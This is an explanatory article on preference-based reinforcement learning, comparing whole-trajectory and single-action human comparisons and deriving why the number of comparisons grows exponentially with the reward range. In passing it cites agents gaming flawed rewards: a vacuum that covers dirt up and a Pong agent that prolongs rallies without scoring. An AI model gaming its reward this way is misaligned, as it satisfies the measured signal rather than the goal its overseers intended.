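# Comparing whole trajectories or single actions in preference-based reinforcement learning, and the exponential cost of a large reward range

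## Basic terms of reinforcement learning from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from people's choices between two options. A person watches two recordings of a robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. Software estimates from many such choices what people value, and trains the system to produce more of it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a broader term that also covers feedback such as corrections and written advice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats preference-based learning as the part of RLHF that relies on relative judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems.

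The two options can be complete runs of behaviour or single actions open to the system at the same moment. This choice affects how much time and money it takes to collect human answers. Under the standard model of how people choose, the worst-case number of comparisons between complete runs grows exponentially with the range of total reward. A small example introduces most of the terms needed to understand that result.

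### A robot crossing a room

Picture a room as a grid 20 rows deep. A robot starts at the near wall, and every move takes it one row forward: straight ahead, or diagonally to the left or right. A narrow rug, one square wide, runs the length of the room, and the owner wants the robot to stay off it. (Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use a similar grid with a rug to compare ways of teaching a robot.)

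The robot's position is the *state* and its move is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly with some randomness. Each action earns a number called the *reward*. In this room, the reward is 1 for a move that ends on bare floor and 0 for a move that ends on the rug. A *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions, the *horizon* H is the number of steps in it, and the *return* is the total reward over a trajectory. With H = 20, a robot that never touches the rug collects a return of 20, and one that ends every move on the rug collects 0. The *reward range*, r_max, is the gap between the best and worst possible returns, which is 20 here.

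Researchers call this kind of problem a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that, apart from chance (a wheel may slip), the next state depends only on the current state and action. Some versions discount later rewards, but the fixed-horizon version adds all rewards at full value.

An action can matter for what it makes possible later as well as for its immediate reward, and a second group of terms captures this. The *optimal action value*, Q*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The *optimal state value*, V*(s), is the optimal action value of the best action in that state. Their difference is the *optimal advantage*:

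A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The optimal advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one. Suppose ten moves remain and the robot stands on bare floor with the rug to its right. Going straight has an optimal action value of 10. Stepping onto the rug earns 0, but the robot can then step off and collect the remaining 9, so this action has an optimal action value of 9 and an optimal advantage of −1. The advantage would also be −1 with nineteen moves left, because the robot would still lose only one point if it acted optimally afterwards.

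### Why people compare instead of scoring

If the owner could write the reward down correctly, ordinary reinforcement learning would be enough. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives several reasons why this is hard. A vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. In a cancer treatment problem, no finite penalty for a patient's death seems right, but an infinite one breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer chooses an arbitrary number. Nobody can write a precise formula for a good answer from a language model, and Lambert calls preference data the proxy signal that replaces such a formula.

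In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people for comparisons rather than numerical scores, mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because an absolute rating depends on whatever baseline the rater has in mind, whereas a comparison shows the rater the baseline.

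The benefit to the learning algorithm is less certain. Christiano and colleagues tested this with simulated raters whose answers were based on the true reward. On simulated robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, where they had clipped the rewards to remove that problem, neither method was consistently better. Comparisons are also limited because a choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information.

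### The Bradley-Terry model

People contradict themselves and each other, so a learner needs a model of how noisy answers relate to the underlying values. Almost all of the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers trajectory A to trajectory B depend only on the difference between their returns:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

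The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If two routes touch the rug equally often, the gap is 0 and the rater picks each with probability 50%. If one route has one extra step on the rug, the gap is 1 and the rater prefers the cleaner route 73% of the time. With four extra steps, the gap is 4 and the rater prefers the cleaner route 98% of the time. Elo ratings in chess similarly use a difference in points to predict the chance of winning.

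In these figures, returns and the reward range are in units of the rater's noise. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) point out in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that one can divide every reward by a temperature, a number that represents this noise, and then set the temperature to 1 for convenience. For a less attentive rater, one step on the rug might be worth only half a unit. Four extra steps then make a gap of 2, and this rater prefers the cleaner route 88% of the time. The reward range falls from 20 to 10, even though the room is the same.

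The sigmoid is an approximation, and it is least plausible when the gap is large. It predicts that a rater will then almost never err, but real people misread a clip or press the wrong button at some steady rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95%. The sigmoid itself also becomes very flat at large gaps, and the slope factor, κ, measures the worst flattening. Jeon and colleagues note that the same kind of formula works for comparisons of single actions, with the optimal action value in place of the return.

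### From answers to a policy

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual procedure in four steps:

1. Collect pairs of trajectories.
2. Ask raters which trajectory in each pair is better.
3. Estimate the reward function from the answers.
4. Run a reinforcement learning algorithm on the estimated reward to obtain a policy.

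In the room example, this means sending the robot across by various routes, asking the owner to compare two recordings at a time, estimating from the answers how much the owner dislikes the robot crossing the rug, and then computing the best route.

The third step normally uses *maximum likelihood*: among all candidate reward functions, choose the one that makes the observed answers most probable. In practice the algorithm maximises the sum, over all answers, of

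log σ(estimated return of the chosen trajectory − estimated return of the rejected one)

Suppose the only unknown is θ, the penalty for one step on the rug. The owner judges 100 pairs in which one route has exactly one extra rug step, and prefers the route with fewer rug steps 73 times. The likelihood is highest when σ(θ) = 0.73, so θ = ln(73/27), or about 0.99. This estimate predicts the owner's answer for every other pair of routes, including pairs the owner has never seen. Christiano and colleagues used a deep neural network in place of θ. The network assigned a reward to each observation and action, and the algorithm added up these rewards over each clip and adjusted the network until the sums matched the answers.

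Some features of the reward stay undetermined however many comparisons the rater answers. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, in a study of robot navigation, that comparisons do not uniquely identify the reward of each step. For example, adding 5 points to every move raises all 20-step returns by 100 but leaves the differences between them unchanged. This shift is harmless because the best policy stays the same. Other gaps are more serious. Comparing two routes that both end at the goal gives no information about how much the rater cares about reaching it.

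This matters in the fourth step, because optimisation favours behaviour with a high estimated reward, even where the estimate is wrong. The resulting policy can therefore be poor even when the estimated reward fits the answers well. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which the policy based on the maximum likelihood estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many comparisons are used. The loss of a pessimistic version, which marks down options that the data barely cover, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

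### Counting the cost

*Sample complexity* is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a stated standard. Usually the standard is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected return is within ε of the best achievable. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the comparisons needed.

There are two kinds of sample. An *environment interaction* is a step that the robot takes, in the world or in a simulator. A *human label* is one answer from a rater. Some algorithms need fewer labels but far more interactions, which is often a good trade-off. Christiano and colleagues asked for feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions, and with 700 human labels per task they nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Raters took only three to five seconds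 per answer, but labelling still cost more than computing. For an Atari game, they estimated about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage and about $25 for computing.

The two counts also depend on different features of a problem. In the analysis by Zhan and colleagues, the number of labels depends on the complexity of the reward, not of the environment's dynamics. A slippery floor makes the robot practise more, but it does not make the owner's taste in routes harder to learn. The theory of comparisons is concerned with the number of labels.

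### When the data arrive

In the *offline* setting, the learner receives a fixed set of trajectories and answers and cannot ask for more. What it can learn depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the data represent the behaviour of the policy one wants to learn. If every recorded route follows the left-hand wall, the learner cannot find out what the owner thinks of routes that cross the rug. Zhan and colleagues object that it is unclear how to obtain data with good coverage in advance.

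Their own method collects all its data before any labelling. The algorithm first learns how the environment responds to actions. It then looks for pairs of policies whose typical behaviour differs in ways that earlier pairs have not covered, and records one trajectory from each policy. Raters can then label the whole batch in parallel, and the same recordings can be reused for a different owner with different tastes. The drawback is that the algorithm cannot use early answers to choose later questions.

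In *online* collection, raters judge the new behaviour that the policy produces as it improves. Christiano and colleagues showed what can go wrong without these later judgments by fitting the reward only to answers from the start of training. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. Early play had not included the situations that the trained agent later reached. Online collection requires raters to be available throughout training, and they may have to wait for the machine between rounds.

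### A written response as many actions or as one

These terms can describe a language model in two ways. The model writes its response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaufmann and colleagues describe each token as an action and the prompt plus everything written so far as the state. The response is then a trajectory that receives a reward only at the end. Alternatively, the prompt is the state and the entire response is a single action, so the horizon is 1 and the problem is called a contextual bandit. Zhu and colleagues take this second view of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human rankings of responses.

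When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, this is a trajectory comparison if each token is an action, and an action comparison if each whole response is an action. The rater's task is the same in both cases. A claim that one kind of comparison needs less data therefore means little for language models without a definition of an action.

### History

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent papers from 2011, one by Riad Akrour and colleagues and the other, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues. Some early work compared single actions. In a 2012 method that Wirth and colleagues describe, the program tries each available action from a sampled state, then follows its current policy, and turns a comparison of the outcomes into a preference between the first actions. Akrour's group asked people about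 whole trajectories. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human time. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) report in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that, in summarisation, training on preferences matched human judgments of quality better than training on automatic scores. InstructGPT then used comparisons of whole responses to general instructions. Raters ranked several responses at once, and the software split each ranking into pairs. Clips remain common in robotics and control, although *SP3O* (2026) notes that nobody has given a theoretical justification for using them instead of full-length trajectories.

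## What a rater compares, a whole trajectory or a single action

The Bradley-Terry model turns a difference in value into a preference probability, but it doesn't specify which value to use. A finished trajectory has a return, but a single action has none of its own because what follows depends on later choices. Zhu and colleagues therefore analyse two models, which can assign the higher probability to different recordings in the same pair.

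### The two formulas

In a trajectory comparison, the rater sees two runs, τ₁ and τ₂, that begin in the same state, and judges them by everything that happened:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))

In an action comparison, the rater sees one state s and two actions, a and b, and judges each by its optimal action value:

P(a preferred to b in s) = σ(Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b))

Both actions share the state, so V*(s) cancels and only the advantages matter:

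Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b) = A*(s, a) − A*(s, b)

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define action comparisons directly in terms of the advantage. The state's value is the same for both actions and cancels, so only the difference between the actions' values matters. Choosing between actions worth 8 and 7 is therefore as hard as choosing between actions worth 108 and 107.

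Fitting a model to comparisons of whole trajectories gives an estimated reward function, and the learner must still run reinforcement learning on it to get a policy. Comparisons of single actions instead let the learner estimate the optimal action values, up to a constant in each state, so it can pick the highest-scoring action in every state without further reinforcement learning.

The trajectory formula is more flexible in one respect, because it can use a reward for the whole run that does not split into steps, such as a metric computed on a finished piece of text. Zhan and colleagues allow this kind of reward. The best action may then depend on the entire history, so comparing single actions makes sense only if the state records that history.

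### Two runs on which the models disagree

In the room example, the robot has eight moves left and is on bare floor beside the rug. Action a goes straight and has an optimal action value of 8. Action b steps onto the rug and has an optimal action value of 7, because the robot can step off again at once.

Run 1 takes action a and stays on bare floor for two more moves. It then steps onto the rug by mistake and stays there for the last five moves, so it returns 3. Run 2 takes action b, leaves the rug immediately and returns 7.

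If the owner compares the runs, the gap is 4 and the owner prefers run 2 with probability 98%. If the owner compares the opening actions, the gap is 1 and the owner prefers a with probability 73%. Both answers are right, because the five later steps on the rug count against run 1 but not against action a, since the robot could have avoided them after taking a.

A short calculation connects the two models. When chance plays no part, the advantage of the action at step t is

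A*(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)

Adding this up over a run cancels all the intermediate state values, and the value at the end is zero. What remains is

return = V*(starting state) + sum of the advantages

Run 1 contains five actions with an advantage of −1, so its return is 8 − 5 = 3. Run 2 contains one such action, so its return is 8 − 1 = 7. A trajectory comparison includes every mistake in each run, while an action comparison isolates one decision. The two comparisons give the same preference if both runs are optimal after the opening action.

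In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) define the *regret* of a segment as the negated sum of its advantages, and assume that raters prefer the segment with less regret. Their preference model matches the trajectory formula if transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

The disagreement matters when a learner uses an answer about trajectories as a label for an action. A program that counts the choice of run 2 as a vote for action b would learn the wrong opening move, even though the owner almost always gives the same answer. A learner that fits a reward to that answer avoids the error. It can infer that the rug is bad because five steps on it are worse than one, and therefore that the robot should go straight. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe linking a trajectory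 preference to the states and actions responsible for it as a general challenge. Comparing single actions removes that problem but requires the rater to know each action's long-run outcome, which the same review calls demanding.

### How luck enters a trajectory answer

Now suppose a polished patch of floor lies ahead. Going round it earns a reward of 0. Crossing it earns 5 if the wheels grip, which happens 40% of the time, and −2 if they slip. The expected reward for crossing is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8, so crossing is the better action. An owner comparing the two actions prefers crossing with probability σ(0.8), or 69%.

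An owner who compares finished runs sees only one outcome of each gamble. The owner prefers the crossing run 99% of the time if the wheels gripped and 12% of the time if they slipped. Averaged over both outcomes, the owner prefers crossing only 47% of the time, even though it is the better choice.

With chance included, the earlier identity gains a term:

return = V*(starting state) + sum of the advantages + luck

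The luck at each step is the reward plus the value of the state actually reached, minus the optimal action value of the action taken. For a crossing, it is +4.2 when the wheels grip and −2.8 when they slip, and its expected value is zero. Knox and colleagues subtract this term when they define regret for environments with chance. In their lottery example, a model based on returns can favour a bad ticket purchase because the ticket happened to win.

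Luck that averages to zero can still distort the ranking, because the sigmoid is nonlinear. Even a very lucky run's probability of winning a comparison cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 5 raises that probability little more than a gain of 3 does. Ranking actions by how often they win can therefore give the wrong order, as it does here. A learner that fits a reward to each outcome and then weights the outcomes by their probabilities still finds that crossing is better.

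That method depends on the rater making mistakes at a predictable rate. A consistent owner would always prefer a grip to going round, and going round to a slip. The owner would give the same answers if a successful crossing earned 2 instead of 5, even though the expected reward of crossing would then be −0.4 and the robot should go round. Knox and colleagues use a similar problem to prove that error-free comparisons of trajectories can leave the best policy undetermined, however many there are. Error-free comparisons of actions would still settle the choice, because the owner would be comparing the gambles themselves.

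Noise therefore carries information about the size of the gap, because a 99% preference implies a larger gap than a 73% preference. To use this information, the learner must know the curve that links gaps to probabilities. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the curve is unknown, even when only two curves are possible. The same can happen if the curve is a hard step, as it is for the perfectly consistent owner.

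### What each kind of answer can recover

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask how much an unlimited supply of answers would reveal about the reward. Trajectory comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model leave two things undetermined: the reward for transitions that no run can reach, and *potential shaping*. Potential shaping assigns every state s a number Φ(s) and adds Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for each move. (With discounting, Φ(new state) is multiplied by the discount factor.) Over a complete run the additions cancel, apart from the value at the start. If all starting states have the same number, every return shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes. A 1999 proof shows that potential shaping also leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

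Action comparisons start from a different place. With enough of them, the learner knows every difference in advantage within a state. The best action always has an advantage of zero, so the learner knows the advantages themselves. Many rewards fit them, however. Choose any number V(s) for each state, with zero at the end of the task, and set

r(s, a) = A*(s, a) + V(s) − expected V(next state)

Every choice of V gives a reward with the same advantages. In the room, setting V to zero everywhere gives a reward of 0 for bare floor and −1 for the rug. Setting V to the number of moves left gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

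This freedom is again potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching result for a policy that chooses actions with probabilities based on their optimal advantages. Such a policy conveys the same information as complete action comparisons. They also find that if an action can lead to several next states, the answers determine only the action's average reward, not the reward for each outcome. The important difference between the two questions therefore appears when outcomes are random. In a room with no randomness and one starting square, complete answers to either question would leave almost the same things about the reward undetermined.

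Comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every step's reward, which is harmless only where every run has the same length. For example, suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the fitted reward is +1 per step instead of −1, the best policy under that reward is to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues found that fitting summed rewards performed catastrophically in grid worlds of this kind unless they added a correction. Comparing complete runs of different lengths does reveal the constant, because it changes the longer run's total reward by more. Comparing actions also reveals it, because the constant changes how a detour affects the total reward.

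A learner can also fit the trajectory formula to answers that reflect advantages. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that what the learner takes for a reward is then an estimate of A*. If the estimate is exact, the mistake doesn't harm the final policy. The best action in every state scores 0, so the best achievable total from any state is 0, and the action with the highest immediate score is always optimal. Running reinforcement learning on these scores therefore only wastes computation.

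If the estimate is inexact, the best score in some states may not be zero. How much harm this does depends on loops, which are paths that return to the state where they began. If the estimated scores around a loop add up to a positive number, a robot that maximises the total can keep raising it by repeating the loop. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites the link between the two fits as a possible reason why the summed-reward model learned good reward functions from the answers of people trained to judge regret.

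### Reusing the answers when the environment changes

An advantage includes the consequences of an action, so it depends on how the environment works. Suppose the owner fits kerbs along the rug, so that a robot that steps onto it can't leave. With eight moves left, that step now loses the robot 8 points instead of 1. The stored advantage of −1 is out of date, but the stored rewards of 1 for bare floor and 0 for the rug are still correct, so the learner can recompute the best route without asking the owner anything.

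Suppose the robot's wheels wear down and now slip on the polished patch 80% of the time. The expected reward for crossing falls to 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so the robot should go round. The old action answers showed only that crossing was worth 0.8 more than going round. They fit the true rewards of 5 for a grip and −2 for a slip, but they fit equally well if crossing earns 0.8 whether or not the wheels slip. A robot that learned this second reward would still cross. Trajectory answers rule it out, because the owner preferred crossings where the wheels gripped to those where they slipped.

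Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result. If the data determine only the average reward over next states, then wherever the transition probabilities change, the expected reward in the new environment could be anything. This holds for any data computable from optimal action values, including action comparisons. A typical case they mention is training in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on the state the system lands in. A designer who can rule that out, or who knows that the reward depends only on visible features such as the floor covering, has more information about the reward in the new environment.

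Trajectory comparisons also give no guarantee in a new environment with states that the old runs could not reach. If the kerbs forced the robot through a cupboard it had never entered, no earlier comparison would show what the owner thinks of the cupboard. A system that stays in the environment where raters judged it doesn't need the extra information in a reward function, because advantages are enough to choose every action.

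### Comparing immediate rewards

A question about two actions can also mean something narrower: which one is better right now, ignoring what follows? Wang and colleagues include this version alongside trajectory comparisons. The states may differ, and the formula is

P((s₁, a₁) preferred to (s₂, a₂)) = σ(r(s₁, a₁) − r(s₂, a₂))

They treat a state and action as an incomplete trajectory, which lets ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms use the fitted rewards step by step. The rater's answers identify the reward up to a constant, and the algorithm computes the long-term consequences. This suits the rug example, where the owner can see the harm of a step as it happens.

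Comparing actions by their immediate reward works badly when the reward comes late. In chess, every move before the last earns nothing, so a rater using this method would answer at random until the final move. Knox and colleagues (2022) give a driving example of the same problem in short clips, of which a single action is the one-step case. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it contains no damage yet.

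The larger danger is that the rater judges something different from what the learner assumes. Suppose action x earns 1 point now and 0 on the next move, while action y earns 0 now and 6 on the next move. A rater who judges immediate reward prefers x 73% of the time. If the learner treats that preference as a judgment of long-term value, it picks x and earns 1 point instead of 6.

The opposite mistake is to treat long-term values as immediate rewards, which counts the future twice. If x in the example instead earns 7 now and nothing later, and y is unchanged, x is better by 7 to 6. A rater who judges long-term value gives x a 7 and the move after it a 0. The rater gives y a 6 and the move after it another 6, because those 6 points are still to come both times. A learner that adds up these scores as if they were immediate rewards gets 7 for x and 12 for y, so it picks y. Shifting the scores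 so that the best action in each state gets 0 fixes this case by turning the values into advantages. The instructions to raters therefore have to specify whether to count future rewards, and the fitted formula has to match them.

### Preferences with no reward behind them

All these formulas assume that a single number describes how good an option is. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its *Markov decision contest* replaces the reward with a preference margin M(x, y), which measures how strongly the user prefers one state-action pair x to another, y. Swapping x and y reverses the sign. Any ordinary reward r defines a margin, M(x, y) = r(x) − r(y). A margin can be written this way only if margins add up, so that the margin of x over z equals the margin of x over y plus that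 of y over z.

Real preferences can break this rule. If a user prefers whichever robot is better on two out of three features, their choices can form a cycle. Majority votes can do the same even when each voter is consistent. In one of the simulated tasks, a tall walking posture beats a fast one, fast beats stable, and stable beats tall, which no reward function can represent.

A policy solves the contest if state-action pairs drawn from its long-run behaviour have an average margin of at least zero against pairs drawn from that of every other policy. The user compares only single state-action pairs, but the algorithm still accounts for later steps. It scores each pair by its average margin against the current policy's own typical behaviour, then adds up the expected scores over future steps to get a long-run value for each action. If the margins come from a reward, this reproduces the ordinary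 advantage of an action under the current policy.

Colaço Carr and colleagues warn against using the Bradley-Terry probability itself as the margin. For example, crossing the polished patch has the higher expected reward but wins only 47% of its comparisons, so a policy chosen to win comparisons would go around it. They recommend instead fitting a margin inside the sigmoid, which recovers the difference in rewards if the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

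They compared two versions of their algorithm with an earlier method that receives its preference signal only at the end of a run, using 13 simulated control tasks with runs of up to 2,048 steps. One version learned significantly faster on 7 of the 11 standard tasks and slower on one, and it was also faster on both tasks with cyclic preferences. When they averaged the step-by-step signal over longer stretches, performance fell on most tasks. This is evidence that finer feedback helps in long tasks, but speed was measured in simulated steps and a program supplied the preferences, so the experiments do not show how many human answers either method would need.

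### When there is only one step

If the horizon is 1, a trajectory consists of one state and one action. Its return is the immediate reward, and with nothing left to happen, this is also the optimal action value:

R(τ) = r(s, a) = Q*(s, a)

When a trajectory is a single action, the trajectory, action and immediate-reward formulas become identical. Wang and colleagues note that this case is the *dueling bandit*, an older problem in which a learner repeatedly compares two options to find the best. The case also covers InstructGPT when the whole response counts as one action, so comparing trajectories is the same as comparing actions there.

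The same distinction applies to text when each token counts as an action. Suppose one response opens well and ends with a serious error, while another opens clumsily and ends correctly. As with the two runs across the room, a rater who compares the finished texts may prefer the second, while a rater who compares only the openings, and imagines the best possible ending for each, may prefer the first.

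The distinction also matters in conversations, because a reply affects what the user writes next. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that the usual method collects judgments of single replies within a conversation and then trains the model as if nothing came afterwards. They suggest interpreting the fitted score as an optimal advantage instead. Under this interpretation, a rater who prefers a clarifying question to a hasty answer has already taken the rest of the conversation into account, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is the right policy for the whole conversation. The training procedure can stay the same, but its justification then depends on raters having considered how the conversation would continue.

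## Why the number of trajectory comparisons grows exponentially with the reward range

The trajectory formula and the action formula pass a difference in value through the same sigmoid, but they have different limits on how large that difference can get. The sigmoid is nearly flat at large differences, so very different rewards lead to almost the same predicted answers there.

Suppose the owner judges 100 pairs of recordings. In every pair, one robot never touches the rug and the other ends all 20 moves on it. θ is again the unknown penalty for one step on the rug. If θ is 1, the reward gap is 20, and the probability that the owner picks the clean run all 100 times is above 99.9999%. If θ is 0.5, the gap is 10, and the probability is still 99.5%. So from a unanimous record, we can hardly distinguish a penalty of 0.5 from a penalty of 1, or of 5. The likelihood keeps rising slightly as θ grows,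 so maximum likelihood returns the largest penalty the designer allows.

This is called *saturation*. One option wins almost every time, so further answers add little information about the size of the gap. A hundred answers about routes that differ by a single rug step are far more useful. In the earlier example, they gave an estimate of 0.99 with a standard error of about 0.23.

### The slope factor

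The slope of the sigmoid at a gap x measures how much the win probability moves when the gap changes slightly. It equals the chance that the better option wins times the chance that it loses:

σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))

Since σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and 1 − σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^x), the reciprocal of the slope is

1/σ′(x) = (1 + e^(−x))(1 + e^x) = 2 + e^x + e^(−x)

| Gap x | How often the worse option wins | Slope | 1/slope |
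|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 in 3.7 | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 1 in 8.4 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.000045 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 0.000000002 | 4.9 × 10^8 |

The e^x term soon dominates. From a gap of 5 onwards, each extra unit multiplies the last column by about 2.7.

The slope factor κ is the largest value of 1/slope over all the gaps that can occur. The reciprocal grows with the gap, so the largest value occurs at the reward range:

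κ = 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max)

κ is never less than 4. We can also calculate it without using rewards. If a rater prefers the best possible run to the worst with probability p, then κ = 1/(p(1 − p)). A probability of 99% gives a κ of about 101, and 99.9% gives about 1,001.

### From errors in probability to errors in reward

Raters only choose which trajectory they prefer, so their answers constrain rewards only through win probabilities. The proofs therefore first bound the error in the probabilities and then convert it into an error in the rewards. Zhan and colleagues do this for offline data in three steps.

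1. The learner keeps every candidate reward function whose likelihood is close to the highest. With high probability, the true reward function is among them. For each one, the mean squared error in its predicted win probabilities is at most a constant times log(M/δ)/N, averaged over the kinds of pairs in the data. Here N is the number of comparisons, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and M is roughly the number of distinguishable reward functions under consideration. This bound does not contain κ.

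2. The mean value theorem converts probabilities into rewards. Between any two points on a smooth curve, the change in height equals the horizontal distance times the slope somewhere in between. The error in a gap is therefore the error in its win probability divided by some slope of the sigmoid, which makes it at most κ times the error in probability. Squaring gives a mean squared error in the gap of at most a constant times κ² log(M/δ)/N.

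3. A coverage coefficient C converts errors on the recorded pairs into a loss for the learned policy. That loss is at most a constant times C κ √(log(M/δ)/N). Setting it equal to ε and solving for N gives a number of comparisons proportional to C² κ² log(M/δ)/ε².

The second step turns a small error in the win probability into a large error in the estimated gap when the true gap is large. Suppose an estimated win probability is half a percentage point too high. If the true gap is 0, the estimated gap is 0.02. If the true gap is 5, the true win probability is 99.33%, and the same half point raises the estimated gap to 6.4. The second step also needs a known limit on the rewards, because estimates on the flat part of the curve could otherwise keep growing. The learner therefore considers only reward functions whose returns stay between 0 and r_max.

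Zhu and colleagues derive the same κ² from the curvature of the likelihood. The more sharply the likelihood curves at its peak, the more precise the estimate. Each comparison adds curvature in proportion to the sigmoid's slope at that pair's gap, so a saturated pair adds almost none. The proof replaces every pair's slope with the smallest possible one, 1/κ, then bounds how far randomness in the answers can shift the peak and divides this by the curvature. The resulting bound on the squared error is proportional to κ²d/N, where d is the number of features that determine the reward.

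The factor κ also appears when the learner chooses new pairs as it goes. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023) bound the total reward the learner loses over T rounds compared with the best policy. The preference-learning part of this bound is proportional to κd√T. Dividing by T gives an average loss of κd/√T per round, which falls to ε after about κ²d²/ε² rounds.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential in earlier guarantees for online training of language models to the same division by the slope. They point out that two responses with very different rewards can have almost the same chance of beating a third. In the room, a run with no rug steps would lose to an all-rug run once in 485 million comparisons, and a run with five rug steps would lose to it once in 3.3 million. No realistic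 number of comparisons with the all-rug run would show which of the other two is better.

### A milder rate for measuring one gap

The κ² in these proofs is partly a result of caution. Zhu and colleagues bound the noise in each answer by a constant, as if a lopsided comparison were as unpredictable as a coin toss. In fact, answers vary less as the gap grows. A single answer has variance p(1 − p), which is exactly the slope of the sigmoid. This gives a better estimate of the cost when a rater compares one pair n times:

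- The variance of the observed win rate is σ′(x)/n.
- The error in the estimated gap is approximately the error in the win rate divided by σ′(x).
- The variance of the estimated gap is therefore about (σ′(x)/n) / σ′(x)², or 1/(n σ′(x)).

One factor of the slope cancels. Reaching a standard error of ε takes about 1/(σ′(x) ε²) answers, which is κ/ε² at the largest gap.

*Fisher information* measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown number. For a comparison with gap x, the information about the gap is σ′(x). By the Cramér–Rao inequality, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below one divided by the total information, so any unbiased estimate from these answers still needs about κ/ε² comparisons.

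Counting upsets, the comparisons in which the worse option wins, gives the same result. When the gap is large, nearly all the information comes from how often upsets happen. Estimating the gap to within half a unit takes about four upsets. At a gap of 10, an upset happens once in 22,000 comparisons, so the estimate takes about 88,000 comparisons.

The cancellation depends on the answers becoming almost perfectly predictable. With the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the variance of an answer never falls below about 0.05, while the slope still shrinks towards zero. At a gap of 10, about 5% of answers favour the trajectory with the lower reward, and nearly all of these are random, which makes the rare informative ones hard to detect. The number of comparisons needed then grows like κ² again, even if the learner knows the exact rate of random answers.

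The table gives the approximate number of answers needed to measure one gap with a standard error of 0.5. The last column shows κ²/ε² without the other factors in the proofs.

| Gap | Bradley-Terry rater (κ/ε²) | Rater who answers at random 10% of the time | κ²/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 20 | 64 |
| 1 | 20 | 26 | 103 |
| 2 | 38 | 59 | 363 |
| 5 | 600 | 5,900 | 90,500 |
| 10 | 88,000 | 110 million | 1.9 billion |
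| 20 | 1.9 billion | 5.5 × 10^16 | 9.4 × 10^17 |

κ grows like e^(r_max) and κ² grows like e^(2r_max), so both are exponential in the reward range. Squaring κ has about the same effect as doubling the reward range, which is why 1.9 billion appears twice.

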